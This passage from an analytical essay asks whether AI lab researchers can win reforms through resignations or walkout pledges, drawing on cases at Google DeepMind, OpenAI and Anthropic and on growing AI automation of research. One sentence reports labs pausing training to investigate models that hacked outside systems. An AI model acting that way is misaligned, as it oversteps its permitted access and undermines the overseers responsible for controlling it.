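The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because Google had ignored a protest two years earlier. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts, investigate how military customers used DeepMind's technology, and set up a new governance body. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* found that Google had taken no decisive action. Anthropic hadn't yet been punished, but Google had already closed its internal forums and begun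 layoffs, and it wanted the military contracts. Five cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

### What followed the resignations over safety

The disputes over military work concerned particular contracts, so it was clear whether the company had given in. Researchers who resign over AGI usually object to the way a whole company is run. Before crediting a resignation with a later change, we would want the company to have done something the researcher asked for, soon after they left and without another obvious reason.

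Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Kokotajlo, only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained by August. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on those who tried to publish research on AGI risks.

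Leike had wanted more computing power for safety research, but OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which would have used it, and moved some of its members to similar work elsewhere in the company. That May, OpenAI set up a safety and security committee, which at first included Altman. The committee may have been a response to the resignations, since OpenAI announced it within two weeks of Leike's departure. But the company was also dealing with a scandal over its exit agreements and had just begun to train a new model. In August, Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, joined the company's board.

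The 14 or so people who left were nearly half of the AGI safety staff but less than 2 per cent of the 770 people OpenAI had employed the previous November. Some of their methods had helped make its chatbots behave well, so the company lost something of commercial value, but it could still train and sell models without them.

Kokotajlo's own resignation, in April 2024, led to a clearer change. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The agreement became public in May, and within days OpenAI withdrew the rule he had defied. It did so because of the publicity, not because it needed him back, and the change didn't affect how fast the company was developing AGI. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but wished he had left before the board crisis.

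Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most, and he planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't, and refused to remove its limits on military use. Many people worried about safety would have been disappointed by the first decision and pleased by the second, but nothing connects either with Sharma.

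Around the same time, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said the team's research was already wrapping up. The stated reasons were different, though the events look connected when a journalist lists them together.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a more visible effect on what his colleagues said. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two senior colleagues publicly confirmed some of his claims. One of them, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems.

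Talk of slowing down followed Coxon's resignation, but much of it had started before he left. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate models that hacked outside systems, and Nolan wrote that they did so partly because of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. The day before Coxon announced his resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for voluntary steps to slow development. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. If Nolan is right about the letter, employees who kept their jobs helped to bring about the pauses in training.

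The resignations of Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon don't show whether the kind of bargaining that an adequacy pledge is meant to allow would work. All three explained why they were leaving, but none of them seems to have publicly offered to stay in return for a specific reform. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff told the board what it had to do to keep them.

### Ten stars or a hundred engineers

Turner thought Google wouldn't care if 100 random research engineers quit, because a few people who are hard to replace drive the work of AI teams. He guessed that ten such people might be enough to change Pichai's mind, and eventually put his hopes in one, Jeff Dean.

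Companies pay for researchers as though he were right. In 2024 Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion on a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The deal also gave Google a licence to the start-up's technology and brought over several of its other researchers. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had a motive to make a rival look desperate.

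These sums reflect what an employer hopes to gain from a star, not what it loses when one leaves. In 2010 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang published a study of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. That is a large effect for one person's absence, but the collaborators still kept up most of their output.

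When chief scientist Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by about 4 per cent, according to 李 (2026), *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职*. That is a loss of $40 billion for every trillion dollars of the company's value, far more than Google could expect from most contracts. But Google announced on the same day that Demis Hassabis was giving up daily control of DeepMind, so investors may have been reacting to that.

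Turner had expected Dean's departure to be a disaster for Google. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the company's usual trend. According to Decrypt, the company credited more computing power and investment in the organisation. Nothing like a collapse has happened so far, but Dean probably contributed to the model before he left, so his absence may do more harm later.

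An episode from early 2018 supports Turner in a different way. Nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have kept each customer's data on separate machines and helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One of Bloomberg's sources said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the engineers he would postpone the feature. Another said they had managed to reduce its scope.

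Bloomberg noted that the air gap wasn't very difficult to build and that Google could easily have given the job to someone else. But colleagues admired the nine who refused, and current and former employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests over Maven. An organiser might therefore do better to recruit people whom colleagues will follow than people with the rarest skills.

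Stars are useful to a campaign only if they are willing to leave. Suppose a reform would cost a company $150 million, a star is worth $100 million more to it than a replacement, and an ordinary engineer is worth $1 million more. If all 100 engineers in a campaign left, the company would lose $100 million and still refuse the reform. Losing two stars would cost it $200 million, so it would accept. If ten stars each have an independent 20 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that at least two leave is 62 per cent, but it falls below 2 per cent if each has only a 2 per cent chance of leaving.

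Turner's experience with Dean suggests that the lower figure may be more accurate. A star researcher can usually afford to resign, but also has a senior position to lose and may be close to the executives making the decision.

Ordinary staff can make a prominent colleague more willing to act, as Turner hoped when he organised the petition to Dean. A prominent colleague can also persuade other staff to leave. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 because the board had removed Sam Altman, and they could follow him to Microsoft.

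### When AI does more of the work

All these calculations assume that a company needs people to build its models, but it needs them for less of the work each year. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the coding instead of writing line by line.

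In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October, according to Decrypt. It said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because an AI can write every line of a change that a person asked for and corrected.

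One argument that staff are losing their leverage is that these figures are changing quickly. If AI does the parts of a job that used to take years to learn, a company can replace Ruth with a less experienced engineer or leave her post empty. Laura Nolan said companies already think AI may be able to replace engineers, and even a manager who only expects this has less reason to give in to a threat to resign. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune thought shrinking headcounts had already made it harder to organise a protest like the one over Maven.

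The opposing argument is that each remaining expert becomes more valuable. An engineer who directs a hundred AI agents is responsible for much more work than one who writes code alone, and a bad decision about what the agents should do could waste weeks of expensive computing. The table shows the hiring model with both effects added, again with invented figures and a reform that costs $1 billion.

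| Effect of AI | Engineer's output | Share a replacement can produce | Loss if she leaves | Departures needed to match the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 75% | $5 million | 200 |
| Makes engineers easier to replace | $20 million | 95% | $1 million | 1,000 |
| Makes each engineer more productive | $100 million | 75% | $25 million | 40 |
| Does both | $100 million | 95% | $5 million | 200 |

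In the last row, the two effects cancel out. Engineers would have more leverage if their output rose by more than it does there, and less if they became even easier to replace. The increase in Anthropic's code doesn't show whether engineers have gained or lost leverage, since 45 times as much code is unlikely to be 45 times as valuable.

Automation also weakens a single resignation more than a mass walkout. If Ruth leaves alone, a colleague can take over her agents, perhaps the same afternoon. But if everyone at Google DeepMind stopped work, nobody would be left to steer the 88 per cent of code changes that still need a human. A walkout by half the staff might do less damage than it once would have, because each person who stayed could direct more agents. This favours a conditional pledge with a high threshold over individual resignations, at least until AI can do most of the steering too.

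Pay and hiring should show whether AI companies are becoming less dependent on their researchers. If companies keep offering very high pay to experienced researchers, they still need them and would be hurt by losing them. If companies stop replacing people who resign, staff will soon be unable to bargain by threatening to leave.
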